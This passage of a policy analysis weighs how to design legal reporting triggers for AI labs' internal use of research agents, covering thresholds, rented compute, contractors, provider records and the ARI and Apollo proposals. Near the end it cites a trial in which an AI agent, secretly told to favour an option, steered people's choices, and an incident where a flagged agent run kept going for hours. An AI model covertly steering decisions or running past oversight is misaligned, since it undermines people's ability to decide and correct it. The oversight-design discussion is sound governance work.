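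Newly covered companies also need time to set up their logs. With a six-month grace period, a lab growing tenfold a year would roughly triple its use before its first filing. A law could instead require companies to start keeping logs, without filing anything, at a lower level such as 250,000 agent-hours a month. A lab would then have about seven months to prepare before reaching one million if its use grows tenfold a year, or two months if its use doubles every month.

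Another option is to require a lab to report when it expects to pass the threshold in the next quarter. Labs plan their compute well ahead, so they have some basis for a forecast. But a lab that expected its internal use to grow tenfold in a year would forecast a 1.8-fold rise for the quarter, and if use doubled every month, the actual rise would be eightfold. A forecast therefore works better as a supplement to a trigger based on actual use than as a replacement for it.

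### Triggers on the rate of change

A legislature could also require a report when use rises quickly, whatever level it has reached. For example, a company might have to file if its agent-hours double within a quarter.

A trigger based on proportional growth could alert a regulator to a sudden change at a lab that is still below the absolute threshold. It also remains useful after a lab has passed that threshold, when the absolute threshold can't flag further growth. It is less sensitive to how use is defined. For example, a lab's measured growth rate is the same whether or not it counts idle sessions, as long as its agents spend a steady share of their time idle and the lab keeps counting the same way.

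The difficulty in measuring growth is keeping the method the same. Pistillo and colleagues criticise AI companies for disclosing this kind of information sporadically and each according to its own metrics. That weakens any comparison, but it rules out a reliable growth rate, which requires taking the same measurement at least twice. When a company starts to log another coding tool, the law should require it to recalculate the earlier quarter by the new method.

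Doubling within a quarter is equivalent to 16-fold growth in a year, so a lab that grows steadily at tenfold a year never meets this threshold. OpenAI's agent time per researcher rose 84%, which would narrowly miss the threshold if the two figures compared are three months apart and pass it if they are two months apart. Its researchers' median spending would pass easily.

The proportional trigger produces false alarms at very small labs. Two founders who run one agent for a few hours a day in March and several agents in June may triple their use without doing anything a government needs to know about. Requiring a minimum amount of use removes these cases. The table shows what happens if a lab must report only when its use has doubled and reached 100,000 agent-hours a month.

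| Lab | Agent-hours a month, start of quarter | End of quarter | Doubling alone | Doubling and at least 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders | 300 | 900 | Reports | Does not report |
| Growing lab | 60,000 | 150,000 | Reports | Reports |
| Large lab | 5 million | 8 million | Does not report | Does not report |

The large lab's use grew by three million agent-hours, which is 20 times the growing lab's entire use, yet the large lab doesn't have to report under either rule. A rule based on doubling has the same problem as a proportional threshold, because doubling is a proportional change. A law could also require reporting when use rises by an absolute amount, such as two million agent-hours in a quarter, which would cover the large lab but not the others.

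Recovery from a pause can cause another kind of false alarm. If a lab's agents stopped for part of a quarter, as some of OpenAI's training did in the summer of 2026, and then resumed, use could double in the next quarter without any real growth. Comparing use with the highest of the previous four quarters, instead of only the most recent one, would avoid this and also prevent false alarms after quiet holiday periods.

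If a lab must report only when its use doubles within a quarter, a lab that grows 1.9-fold every quarter never reports, even though its use rises 13-fold in a year. The simplest fix is to measure growth from the lab's last report instead of from the previous quarter. A lab would file when it first reached one million agent-hours a month, then again each time its use had doubled since its last report. In effect, the law would have absolute thresholds at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million and so on, and the regulator would never have to add a new one. A lab growing tenfold a year would file every 3.6 months, and one whose use doubled monthly would file every month. A lab with steady use would file only once, so the law would still need to require a report at least once a year.

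Legislators could leave the amount of change undefined, as ARI proposes. ARI would require companies to file within four business days of discovering a "material" shift in automation, and would leave the detailed rules to the regulator.

Not everyone agrees that the law should require such figures. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that companies publish how their R&D staffing and their use of AI for R&D change over time. It did not recommend making this mandatory, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to information about risk management. Voluntary publication costs less, and companies can adapt it as their tools change. But a company could stop publishing in the quarter when its use took off, which is when a rate-of-change trigger is meant to apply.

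### Labs that hover around a threshold

Fast growth makes it rare for a lab to hover near an absolute threshold. A lab that grows tenfold a year goes from 10% below the threshold to 10% above it in about a month. A lab that grows 20% a year takes more than a year to cover the same distance, and ordinary variation could move it back and forth across the threshold several times in that period.

By contrast, a lab that hires as fast as it adds agents can stay close to a proportional threshold indefinitely, even if its agent-hours grow tenfold a year. Its ratio might rise above three to one when it gives its staff a better model, then fall below when the next recruits arrive.

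When a lab moves in and out of a reporting duty, it has to keep its logging system running anyway, and the regulator gets a record with gaps. A lab that averages 0.96, 1.03, 0.98, 1.05 and 0.97 million agent-hours a month in five successive quarters would change status four times under a single threshold of one million.

The usual solution is to set the exit level below the entry level. A lab might enter at one million agent-hours a month and leave only after four consecutive quarters below 700,000. The lab in the example would then enter in the second quarter and stay in. A lab whose use has collapsed would have to file for another year, but those filings would be short.

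Requiring four quarters also keeps a company reporting through a brief safety pause. If a company stops much of its agents' work because something has gone wrong, its use might drop below the exit level for weeks, and the regulator would have good reason to want the next filing.

### Leaving the regime

A lower exit level isn't enough to keep a fast-growing lab covered by a proportional threshold. Suppose the lab from the start of this section enters at 18% and may leave at 12%. If its agents' use of compute keeps rising fourfold a year and its total compute fivefold, the agents' share falls to about 11.5% after two years. The lab may then leave, even though its agents use 16 times as much compute as when it entered.

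| Year | Agents' compute | Total compute | Share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 20% | Enters |
| 2 | 40 | 250 | 16% | Stays in |
| 3 | 160 | 1,250 | 12.8% | Stays in |
| 4 | 640 | 6,250 | 10.2% | Leaves |

The lab stops having to report when its agents use 64 times as much compute as when it first had to report. A law can prevent this by also requiring the amount of use to fall below that initial level before a lab can stop reporting.

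An absolute threshold has the same weakness if the law raises it every year. If the threshold rises from one million to 4.6 million in line with the world's capacity to run agents, a lab that triples its use from 1.5 million to 4.5 million no longer has to report. Unless the law is meant to cover only the heaviest users, a lab that has had to report should be able to stop only if its own use falls.

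ARI proposes no separate rule for when labs can stop reporting, but a lab could also leave by no longer meeting the spending test. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations will always meet the compute test, but the spending test counts only the past year's spending on training. A lab that moved most of its compute from training to running research agents could therefore fall below $100 million and stop reporting just as its research became more automated. Counting spending on internal agents towards the $100 million would close this gap.

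Whichever exit rule applies, a company that leaves should file a final report giving the reason, because a drop in its own agent-hours may mean it has stopped the work or moved it to another company's systems.

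## Work run on other companies' computers and models

A lab can hand much of its research to agents without running any of them on a computer it owns. It can rent chips and run its own model on them. It can pay for access to another company's model, usually by the token. Or it can have a contractor or an affiliate (another company in the same group) run the agents and deliver the results.

A statute could count this work narrowly or broadly. An ownership rule would count agents only when they run on compute the lab owns. A control rule would also count agents on chips the lab rents, because the lab decides what runs on them. The broadest rule would count all AI work that anyone does for the lab's research, whoever owns the chips or the model.

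Suppose a lab owns 20 units of compute and rents 80, and its agents run only on the rented units. Under the ownership rule it reports 0%, because its agents use none of the 20 units it owns. Under the control rule it reports the agents' share of all 100 units, which could be as high as 80%. If agents use 30 of the rented units and training uses the other 50, the lab reports 30%.

In the next table, the agents use all 80 rented units and run for three million hours a month. The other two labs also own 20 units but buy the same agent work instead of renting chips.

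| How the agents run | Ownership rule | Control rule | All work done for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's model on rented chips | 0%; no agent-hours | 80%; 3 million | 80%; 3 million |
| Another company's model, through a paid interface | 0%; no agent-hours | 0%; no agent-hours | 80%; 3 million |
| A contractor's agents on the contractor's chips | 0%; no agent-hours | 0%; no agent-hours | 80%; 3 million |

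The last column adds the outside compute to both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 80 ÷ (20 + 80).

An ownership rule can undercount internal use under either type of threshold, but it can overcount only under a proportional one. If the first lab moved training to its rented chips and ran agents on all 20 of its own units, agents would use 100% of the compute it owns but only 20% of the compute it controls. A carelessly drafted statute could count agents on all chips but divide by owned compute, which would give the lab in the table's first row a share of 400%.

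A lab can run someone else's open-weight model on chips it rents. A control rule covers this if the statute refers to any AI system the lab uses, but if the statute refers only to the lab's own models, the lab can avoid reporting by switching to someone else's.

### Anthropic's rented compute

A rule that counts only agents running on a company's own computers would probably miss most of the agents at Anthropic, which rents computing from three main cloud providers. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Forlini reports that Anthropic also signed deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. The rule would record none of the roughly 30,000 agents working at Anthropic at any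 one time in August if they all ran on rented chips.

It is becoming harder to tell whether a company owns or rents its compute. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing purchase and lease agreements for a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. But outside partners will secure the buildings and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A company's lawyers could argue either way about whether it owns such compute. A rule based on control would avoid that dispute, because Anthropic decides what runs there whether or not it is the owner.

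Long contracts could also affect how much a lab uses its own agents. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes its three cloud providers the minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. If sales fell, the company would have spare chips it had already paid for, and its research agents would be an obvious use for them. Internal use could therefore rise in a quarter when the business was doing badly.

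### Paying for another company's model

A lab that buys access to an outside model receives a bill, so it can easily report tokens or spending. It can often report agent-hours too, because it has the session logs when its own software runs the agent and only calls the outside model for each step. If the provider hosts the whole agent, those logs are with the provider.

The lab usually doesn't know how much compute the provider used, and it needs that figure to calculate a share of compute. Suppose chip-hours cost $2.50 each, and a lab controls one million of them a month, uses them all for training, and pays $2 million a month for agents that run on an outside model.

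- If the provider charges twice what its compute costs, the agents used 400,000 chip-hours, and their share is 28.6% (400,000 ÷ 1.4 million).
- If the provider charges five times what its compute costs, they used 160,000 chip-hours, and their share is 13.8% (160,000 ÷ 1.16 million).

The lab would cross a 20% threshold in the first case but not in the second, and only the provider knows which case is right.

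*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses the same problem in counting the compute behind a new model. It would count what a developer buys from others and allow reasonable estimates when the developer can't get exact figures. The developer would have to justify each estimate in an itemised report that an auditor could check. The paper also recommends separate triggers for cost and compute, because a developer knows the price of the queries it buys even when it doesn't know how much compute they used.

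Casper and colleagues' principles concern the development of a model, but most of them also apply to the everyday use of agents. One that needs adapting would exclude the compute used to produce freely available resources, such as open-weight models. That exclusion makes sense, but a usage rule should still count the agents that a lab runs with those models.

### Contractors

When a contractor runs agents for a lab, it is unclear whose working hours belong in the denominator of a proportional threshold. Suppose a lab's 500 researchers work 80,000 hours a month, and the lab runs 160,000 agent-hours itself. A contractor's 100 employees run another 480,000 agent-hours for it.

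| What the rule counts | Agent-hours | Human hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | 160,000 | 80,000 | 2.0 |
| The contractor's agents, but not its staff | 640,000 | 80,000 | 8.0 |
| The contractor's agents and staff | 640,000 | 96,000 | 6.7 |
| The same, plus 4,000 contract workers who grade model answers by hand | 640,000 | 736,000 | 0.9 |

The last row could be a serious loophole. If contract workers count, a lab that pays thousands of people to grade answers falls far below a three-to-one threshold, however heavily its researchers rely on agents. A statute could limit the denominator to people who design, run or analyse research. An absolute threshold doesn't need this distinction, because it depends only on agent-hours.

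Any rule that covers contractors also has to separate commissioned work from ordinary purchases. If a vendor's agents spend 500,000 hours making a set of training tasks and the vendor sells it to five labs, each lab could report all the hours as work done for it, for a total of 2.5 million agent-hours. Splitting the hours in proportion to what each lab paid would avoid this, but the vendor would have to tell every customer how many hours went into the product. It would be simpler to count only work that a lab commissions, though a lab could then avoid reporting the hours by asking the vendor to sell the same thing as a standard product.

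The contractor has the logs in either case. It is probably most practical to make the lab file the report and require it to get monthly totals from its contractors, as it would for any other figure it needs for its accounts. Otherwise a small firm that works for several labs might have to file with the regulator itself.

### Adding affiliates together

SB 53 already has a method for corporate groups, because its $500 million revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The law defines an affiliate as a company that, directly or through other companies, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

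Combining affiliates' figures works for revenue because adding a company can't lower the total. It would also work for an absolute threshold, as long as the law added only the agent-hours that each affiliate uses for AI R&D.

Counting an affiliate's hours with a lab's can bring the lab below a proportional threshold that it exceeds alone. Suppose the threshold is three agent-hours per human hour, and each researcher works 160 hours a month. A lab with 500 researchers and 320,000 agent-hours a month has a ratio of four to one, and a sister company with 1,500 researchers and 240,000 agent-hours has a ratio of one to one. Together they have 560,000 agent-hours and 320,000 human hours, a ratio of 1.75 to one. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a report whenever either the lab or the group exceeds the threshold.

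Affiliates might also count the same work twice. If a subsidiary's AI agents do research for its parent, both companies may log the hours. Accountants cancel out sales between companies in a group when they prepare its combined accounts, and usage filings would need a similar step every month.

A control test would leave out some close relationships too. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each made significant investments in Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. The three investors are therefore probably not affiliates, and their use of agents would not count towards Anthropic's total. Leaving them out seems right as long as they do separate research. For joint projects, Casper and colleagues use a broader definition, which treats companies in a formal partnership to build a model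 as a single developer. This would also cover many contractors, but not companies that cooperate without a formal agreement.

### What a provider can see

A regulator could also ask the companies that sell chips or model access. They already keep records in order to bill their customers.

| Seller | What it can report | What it usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that rents out chips | Customer, chip-hours, payment | How many agents ran, how many tokens they used, whether the work was AI research |
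| Company that sells access to its model | Customer, tokens, payment | Whether the work was AI research, unless it examines the requests |
| Either one, selling through a reseller | The reseller and the total it bought | Who the final customer was |

Providers can report how much a customer uses, but not what share of the customer's work that represents. For example, a model provider could tell a regulator that a lab had used 100 billion tokens in a month, but not what fraction of the lab's research this was, because it doesn't know how much other compute the lab has or how many hours its staff worked. A regulator can therefore check an absolute threshold without relying entirely on the lab, which is a considerable advantage over a proportional one.

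The check is incomplete if the lab uses several suppliers. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among four families of chips at different cloud providers, according to Forlini. A lab that ran 400,000 agent-hours with each of three providers would exceed the illustrative threshold of one million, but each provider would see only a third of the activity. The regulator would have to combine the providers' records using a common unit, because an hour on one chip can involve much more computation than an hour on another.

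Finding out whether the work is AI research is harder. OpenAI sorted its own researchers' agent tokens into categories of AI R&D work, so a model provider could probably sort its customers' requests in a similar way. But it would have to analyse the customers' unpublished work. A cloud provider that only rents out chips may have no access to the text.

#### Counting the same work twice

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also use Anthropic's models. Suppose a research team at Microsoft uses Claude for an hour, and Anthropic runs Claude on chips it rents from Amazon. Microsoft would have a record of the session, Anthropic of the tokens and Amazon of the chip-hours. If each company reported the hour as AI use, one agent-hour would appear in the national total three times.

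The simplest solution is to assign the hour to the company whose research it serves, in this case Microsoft. Anthropic and Amazon could still report what they sold, but the regulator would use their filings only as a check. For the lab with 20 units of its own and 80 rented, the providers' filings should add up to 80. If the lab reported only 50 rented units, the regulator could ask about the other 30. If the regulator instead added the providers' 80 units to the lab's 100, it would count the rented units twice and get 180.

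Matching the totals confirms only the denominator of a proportional threshold. The regulator still depends on the lab for the numerator, because the totals don't show how the lab divided the compute between agents and training.

#### Rivals and confidentiality

Forlini notes that Anthropic's cloud suppliers compete with it, and that its prospectus warns they may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. Requiring cloud suppliers to report on customers' research could make this worse, because Google or Microsoft would have to look closely at what a competitor was doing to find out whether a job was AI R&D.

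A law could limit what providers learn about a lab by having the two report separately. Providers would send the regulator only the customer's name, the amount used and the dates, all of which they already know. The lab would state the purpose of the work in its own confidential filing, and only the regulator would see both reports.

Some of this information is already public, but not in a useful form. SpaceX's prospectus gives the price of its agreement with Anthropic as $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The larger deals with Google and Amazon appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of broader totals. Even an exact contract price doesn't show how much of the available computing a lab actually uses. Monthly chip-hours would be more sensitive than the price because they could reveal when a lab had started a large training run.

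### Precedents for duties on providers

The United States has tried several times to make companies check who uses advanced computing. These rules mainly concern foreign customers and national security. None requires a report on how far a lab has automated its research, but they show which facts a government can reasonably expect a computing provider to know.

#### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

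*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do.

Providers would also have had to report certain AI training by foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty would have applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in a large AI model with the potential to help with malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately not looking. But the provider would have had to judge what a customer's model might be able to do, which is much harder than measuring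 how much computing power the customer used.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the proposal's goal but argued that flaws in its design would make it ineffective. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) also objected to the proposal, on behalf of cloud providers and other internet infrastructure companies, most of them small or medium-sized.

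The Department of Commerce's proposed rule never took effect. Its AI reporting duty rested on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as a proposal that the department has not finalised.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call for a similar duty on 8 December 2026, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Cloud providers would have to screen customers who develop AI on the providers' computers and report questionable behaviour. Reports would depend on what a customer appears to be doing, so a well-behaved lab could automate all of its research without prompting one.

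#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses an absolute threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

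Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that lets regulators add up different kinds of chips. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. The threshold measures capacity, so it doesn't depend on whether the customer uses the chips for agents or training, or how heavily.

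The count covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. A customer that rented ten million units from each of three unconnected centres would apparently stay below the threshold at each one. Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to consider whether the rule would add them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves the affected customers. Lawmakers drafting a usage law should expect similar advice, and should count each lab's total use across all its suppliers instead of what each site provides.

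The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that later begins to serve such customers above the threshold needs a licence. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A usage law could take the same approach when a lab moves its agents to a new provider.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Someone has to establish what the chips are used for before the exception can apply, and the customer has a good reason to help because the exception lets it keep its compute. A usage law could create the same incentive by assuming that a lab's large compute purchases are for AI R&D unless the lab provides evidence that they aren't.

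#### A proportional limit in chip exports

American export policy also includes a proportional limit. A January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau requires licence applicants to show that the total processing performance of these exports won't exceed 50% of what they ship to customers in the United States (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Applicants must also name certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely and describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised access.

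The 50% limit is practical because shipping records contain both numbers needed to calculate the percentage. A cloud provider wouldn't have either of the numbers needed to calculate a lab's agent share.

### Rules that cover only some models

A lab can also move work between models on the same chips, as OpenAI's data from August 2026 shows. OpenAI had restricted its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. The number of chips used for the Astra models' reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

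Based on these percentages, the Astra class had an estimated 25.5% of the total before the restriction.

| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |
| Astra-class share | 25.5% | 10.6% |

If a law had counted only Astra-class models in this work, OpenAI would have dropped below both a proportional threshold of 20% and an absolute threshold of 20 units in the same week, even though the total fell by only about 2%. Neither kind of threshold can measure a lab's activity if the lab can move work to models that the law doesn't count.

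The data is only indirect evidence of how labs would respond to a reporting law. It covers one week of reinforcement learning, after a security restriction made Astra harder to use. Having to file a report would be much less burdensome, so labs would have less reason to switch. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra experiments in the preceding weeks were tests of new safety and security measures. Still, OpenAI's researchers found other uses for the chips within days, and OpenAI expects compute to move to other research whenever new controls affect part of it.

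A usage trigger should therefore count a lab's total use of AI models, including open-weight models and those it pays others to run. The lab can then list the models separately in its filing. However, a trigger based on agent-hours might require a report from a lab whose agents mostly use small models for simple chores. Measuring compute or spending instead would give larger models more weight while still counting smaller ones.

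## Combining thresholds, or doing without them

A law can combine the two kinds of threshold by requiring a report from any company that reaches either one, or only from companies that reach both. It can also drop the usage trigger and require every covered company to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed a version of this last design. GovAI, OpenAI and the Institute for Progress (IFP) have also published positions, none of which asks for a numerical usage trigger.

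### Rules with two tests

Suppose a lab's agents run for *A* hours a month and its researchers work *H* hours. The absolute threshold is *T* agent hours a month, and the proportional threshold is *R* agent hours per researcher hour. If meeting either threshold is enough, the lab reports once *A* reaches the smaller of *T* and *R* × *H*. If the law requires both, the lab reports once *A* reaches the larger.

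A legislature could also set a minimum amount of use and apply the ratio only above it. This is mathematically the same as the "both" rule with a lower *T*.

The table shows the monthly agent-hours at which labs of three sizes would have to report, using the illustrative proportional threshold of three to one, the illustrative absolute threshold of one million, and a minimum of 100,000.

| Rule | 20 researchers | 500 researchers | 5,000 researchers |
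|---|---|---|---|
| Either threshold | 9,600 | 240,000 | 1 million |
| Both thresholds | 1 million | 1 million | 2.4 million |
| At least 100,000, and three to one | 100,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| At least 100,000 and three to one, or one million at any ratio | 100,000 | 240,000 | 1 million |
| Coverage test only | Any amount, if covered | Any amount, if covered | Any amount, if covered |

The "either" rule covers every lab that one of the thresholds would cover alone, including small labs that rely heavily on agents and large labs where each person uses them moderately. It is also the hardest rule to avoid, since a company has to get below both thresholds. Its drawback is that it would produce many filings from tiny labs. The lab with 20 researchers would have to report once it had about 13 agents running day and night.

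The "both" rule covers only labs that are large and heavily automated. It would produce the fewest filings of the four usage-based rules, but it is easy to escape. For example, a lab with 2,500 researchers and 1.3 million agent-hours a month has a ratio of 3.25. If it moves 250 people who don't use agents into its research division, the ratio falls to 2.95 and it no longer has to report, even though its agents' work hasn't changed. Under the "either" rule it would still have to report, because it is above one million agent-hours a month.

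A growing lab also comes under an "either" rule sooner than a "both" rule, because it needs to cross only one of the two thresholds. The lab with 200 researchers whose agent-hours grow tenfold a year without any hiring would come under the "either" rule after 3.4 months and the "both" rule after 15.6.

Applying a ratio only above a minimum excludes the two-founder start-ups but still misses the large lab with moderate use. The fourth rule in the table catches that lab by also covering any company that reaches one million agent-hours, whatever its ratio. It is probably the best of the usage-based rules, but the legislature would have to keep three numbers up to date, and all three would soon be outdated.

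### Reporting by every covered company

The other option is to select companies by training compute, spending or revenue, and require all of them to report their internal use, whatever its level. A covered lab that hardly uses agents would then have to report, which a usage trigger wouldn't require, while a lab outside the coverage test wouldn't have to report even if agents ran its entire research programme.

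Under this design, nobody has to work out whether a lab has crossed a threshold, so a dispute about idle sessions can change a figure in the lab's filing but not whether it has to file. A lab also gains nothing by keeping its count just below a threshold. The regulator gets figures from before a lab's use rises sharply, which it needs to recognise the rise.

The extra burden is small if the coverage test is strict. If logging and filing cost a lab $500,000 a year, that would be 0.5% of the $100 million a developer must spend on training to be covered under ARI's test. A lab with little to report could also file a short report.

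The states already have most of the reporting system in place, since their large developers submit risk summaries every three months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes using such periodic reports, along with public documents, to disclose four kinds of information: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

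There is a loose federal precedent. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act to collect information privately about frontier AI development (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, IFP). That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, which it never finalised.

### The ARI blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released its blueprint for federal AI law on 10 August, shortly after several cyber incidents involving AI. The plan has three parts: minimum federal standards for companies' safety frameworks, examinations to check that companies meet them, and disclosure of how far AI R&D has been automated. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

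ARI gives three reasons for singling out AI R&D automation. First, it could speed up every other risk, until capabilities advance faster than the regulator updates its standards. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the best time to set up disclosure is early. Third, experts disagree about whether automated research will accelerate or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence that could settle the question have reasons to keep it private.

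#### What companies would file

Under the blueprint, a developer files every quarter if it meets both coverage tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million of training spending in the past year, regardless of how much it uses AI internally.

The filings cover four broad categories of activity. Congress would write these into the statute and leave subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines to the regulator, so that the programme could still work if companies changed how they build AI. In each category, the main figure is the share of compute devoted to autonomous work. A company's own estimates, such as researcher-equivalent hours, can only supplement it.

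Each filing also describes the state of human review. ARI wants a fixed test of whether oversight is meaningful. Its conditions would include whether people can and do step in before an agent's output enters the wider research process, and whether a supervisor can still check each action given the volume and speed of that output. As supporting evidence, companies would report the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

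If automation shifts materially between quarters, a company must file again within four business days of discovering the shift. The new filing must include auditable measures of the change and any steps it has triggered under the company's own safety framework. The regulator would decide what counts as material. It could use a doubling since the last filing, or another of the rate-of-change triggers, in which case the law would again include a usage threshold, this time to trigger earlier reporting.

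#### Why it prefers compute to researcher-equivalent hours

Researcher-equivalent hours are presumably the hours a human researcher would have needed to do the agents' work. This measure is closer than a chip count to what a government wants to know, but no human did the work, so there is no record to check the estimate against. Suppose agents run 200 experiments in a week. A company that assumes each would take a human ten hours reports 2,000 hours, while a company that assumes two hours reports 400. An auditor could call either figure unreasonable but couldn't show that it was false.

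Schedulers and bills record compute use, but whether a run was autonomous is harder to audit. If an agent submits a job through an engineer's account, the scheduler may show the engineer's name, and if the engineer clicked "approve" first, the company might say the run wasn't autonomous. The regulator would need a rule for both cases before it could compare two companies' shares of autonomous compute.

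It would also have to choose the denominator, because the blueprint's wording allows two readings. Suppose a company uses 200 units of compute, 40 of them for experiments, and agents run 10 of those 40 autonomously. The agents' share is 25% of the compute for experiments but 5% of the company's total. The first reading is much better, because a new training run or a popular product wouldn't change the share. But a share within a category can hold steady while everything in the category grows tenfold. Asking for the amount of compute as well as the share would fix that with almost no extra work, since the company needs the amount to calculate the share.

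#### What the coverage test misses

The blueprint is meant to cover "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", and a developer that falls below either of its two tests is not covered. Some labs reach high capability without a training run of 10^26 operations, by distilling a larger model or training more efficiently. Others may do all their research with agents built on another company's model and never train a large model themselves. A third kind has moved most of its spending from training to running agents.

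The spending test may also exempt more labs as computing gets cheaper. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $174 million at $2.50 each. At that price, one such run in the past year is enough to meet both tests. If the price of an operation halved, the run would cost about $87 million, and a lab that trained nothing else that year would be exempt.

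ARI acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. It proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities, with help from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It does not propose a similar review of the $100 million threshold.

A law could fill part of the gap by also covering companies based on their usage, for example any company that uses at least ten million agent-hours a month for AI R&D, whether or not it trains models. An absolute figure suits this purpose because the regulator could partly check it against cloud and model providers' records, and because a ratio would bring in thousands of start-ups.

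#### The October proposal

ARI returned to the subject in late October with a proposal specifically about disclosure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes it as a way to give federal policymakers a closer look at how AI is used to develop new models. The proposal came as a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

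According to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026), the proposal would make large AI companies report "whether and how extensively" their own technology helps to build new models. "Whether" suggests that a company with little automation would still have to answer, as in the August blueprint. "Their own technology" would be a poor phrase for a statute, because a lab that used a competitor's model for the same work could answer no. But these phrases come from a journalist's summary and may not match ARI's wording.

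### Apollo Research's case against counting work

Pistillo and colleagues think governments should ask how much control people have given up to AI, rather than how much work it does. They divide the handoff of research to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The share of code that AI writes, the volume of code and the number of agent-workdays per human workday all measure the first part of the handoff, which they consider nearly complete at the leading companies. They also think companies now use agents so freely that any ratio of AI to human work will probably be inflated and a poor measure of how much control people have given up.

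They would have companies report on review and decision-making instead.

| Question | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Do people catch what the monitors miss? | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers |
| How fast do people respond? | Time from an agent's action to the flag, from flag to review, and from review to a fix |
| How far do agents set the direction? | Automation level for each type of task, with a flag on any line of research in which AI leads every task |
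| What can agents start by themselves? | Compute that they may allocate to experiments without approval, and their access to training runs |
| Which decisions stay with people? | A list of reserved decisions, and any case in which an agent made one anyway |
| Do people really decide? | Share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that people reject |

Tests with planted flaws have precedents. For example, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images to see how often the screeners notice them. There is also some reason to doubt that a person who signs off on a decision actually made it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

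Response time matters because agents keep working while people investigate. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

#### Does the objection defeat a reporting threshold?

Once AI writes more than 90% of a company's code, that share has little room to rise, so it is no longer a useful measure of progress. A reporting threshold, however, is meant to separate labs that should start reporting from labs that needn't yet. A threshold of 50% of code no longer distinguishes between the leading labs, but it might still distinguish them from a lab that has only begun to use agents. If every covered lab has passed the threshold, the law works as if it had no usage trigger, and the regulator loses no reports.

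A more serious objection is that these figures measure quantity and not quality. Suppose a lab with 3,000 researchers has only 50 agents, but they run day and night, choose the experiments and launch the training runs. That is 36,000 agent-hours a month, or 0.075 for each human hour. The lab is far below both illustrative thresholds, so no combination of them would cover it, even though its 50 agents have more influence over the next model than 10,000 agents fixing bugs would.

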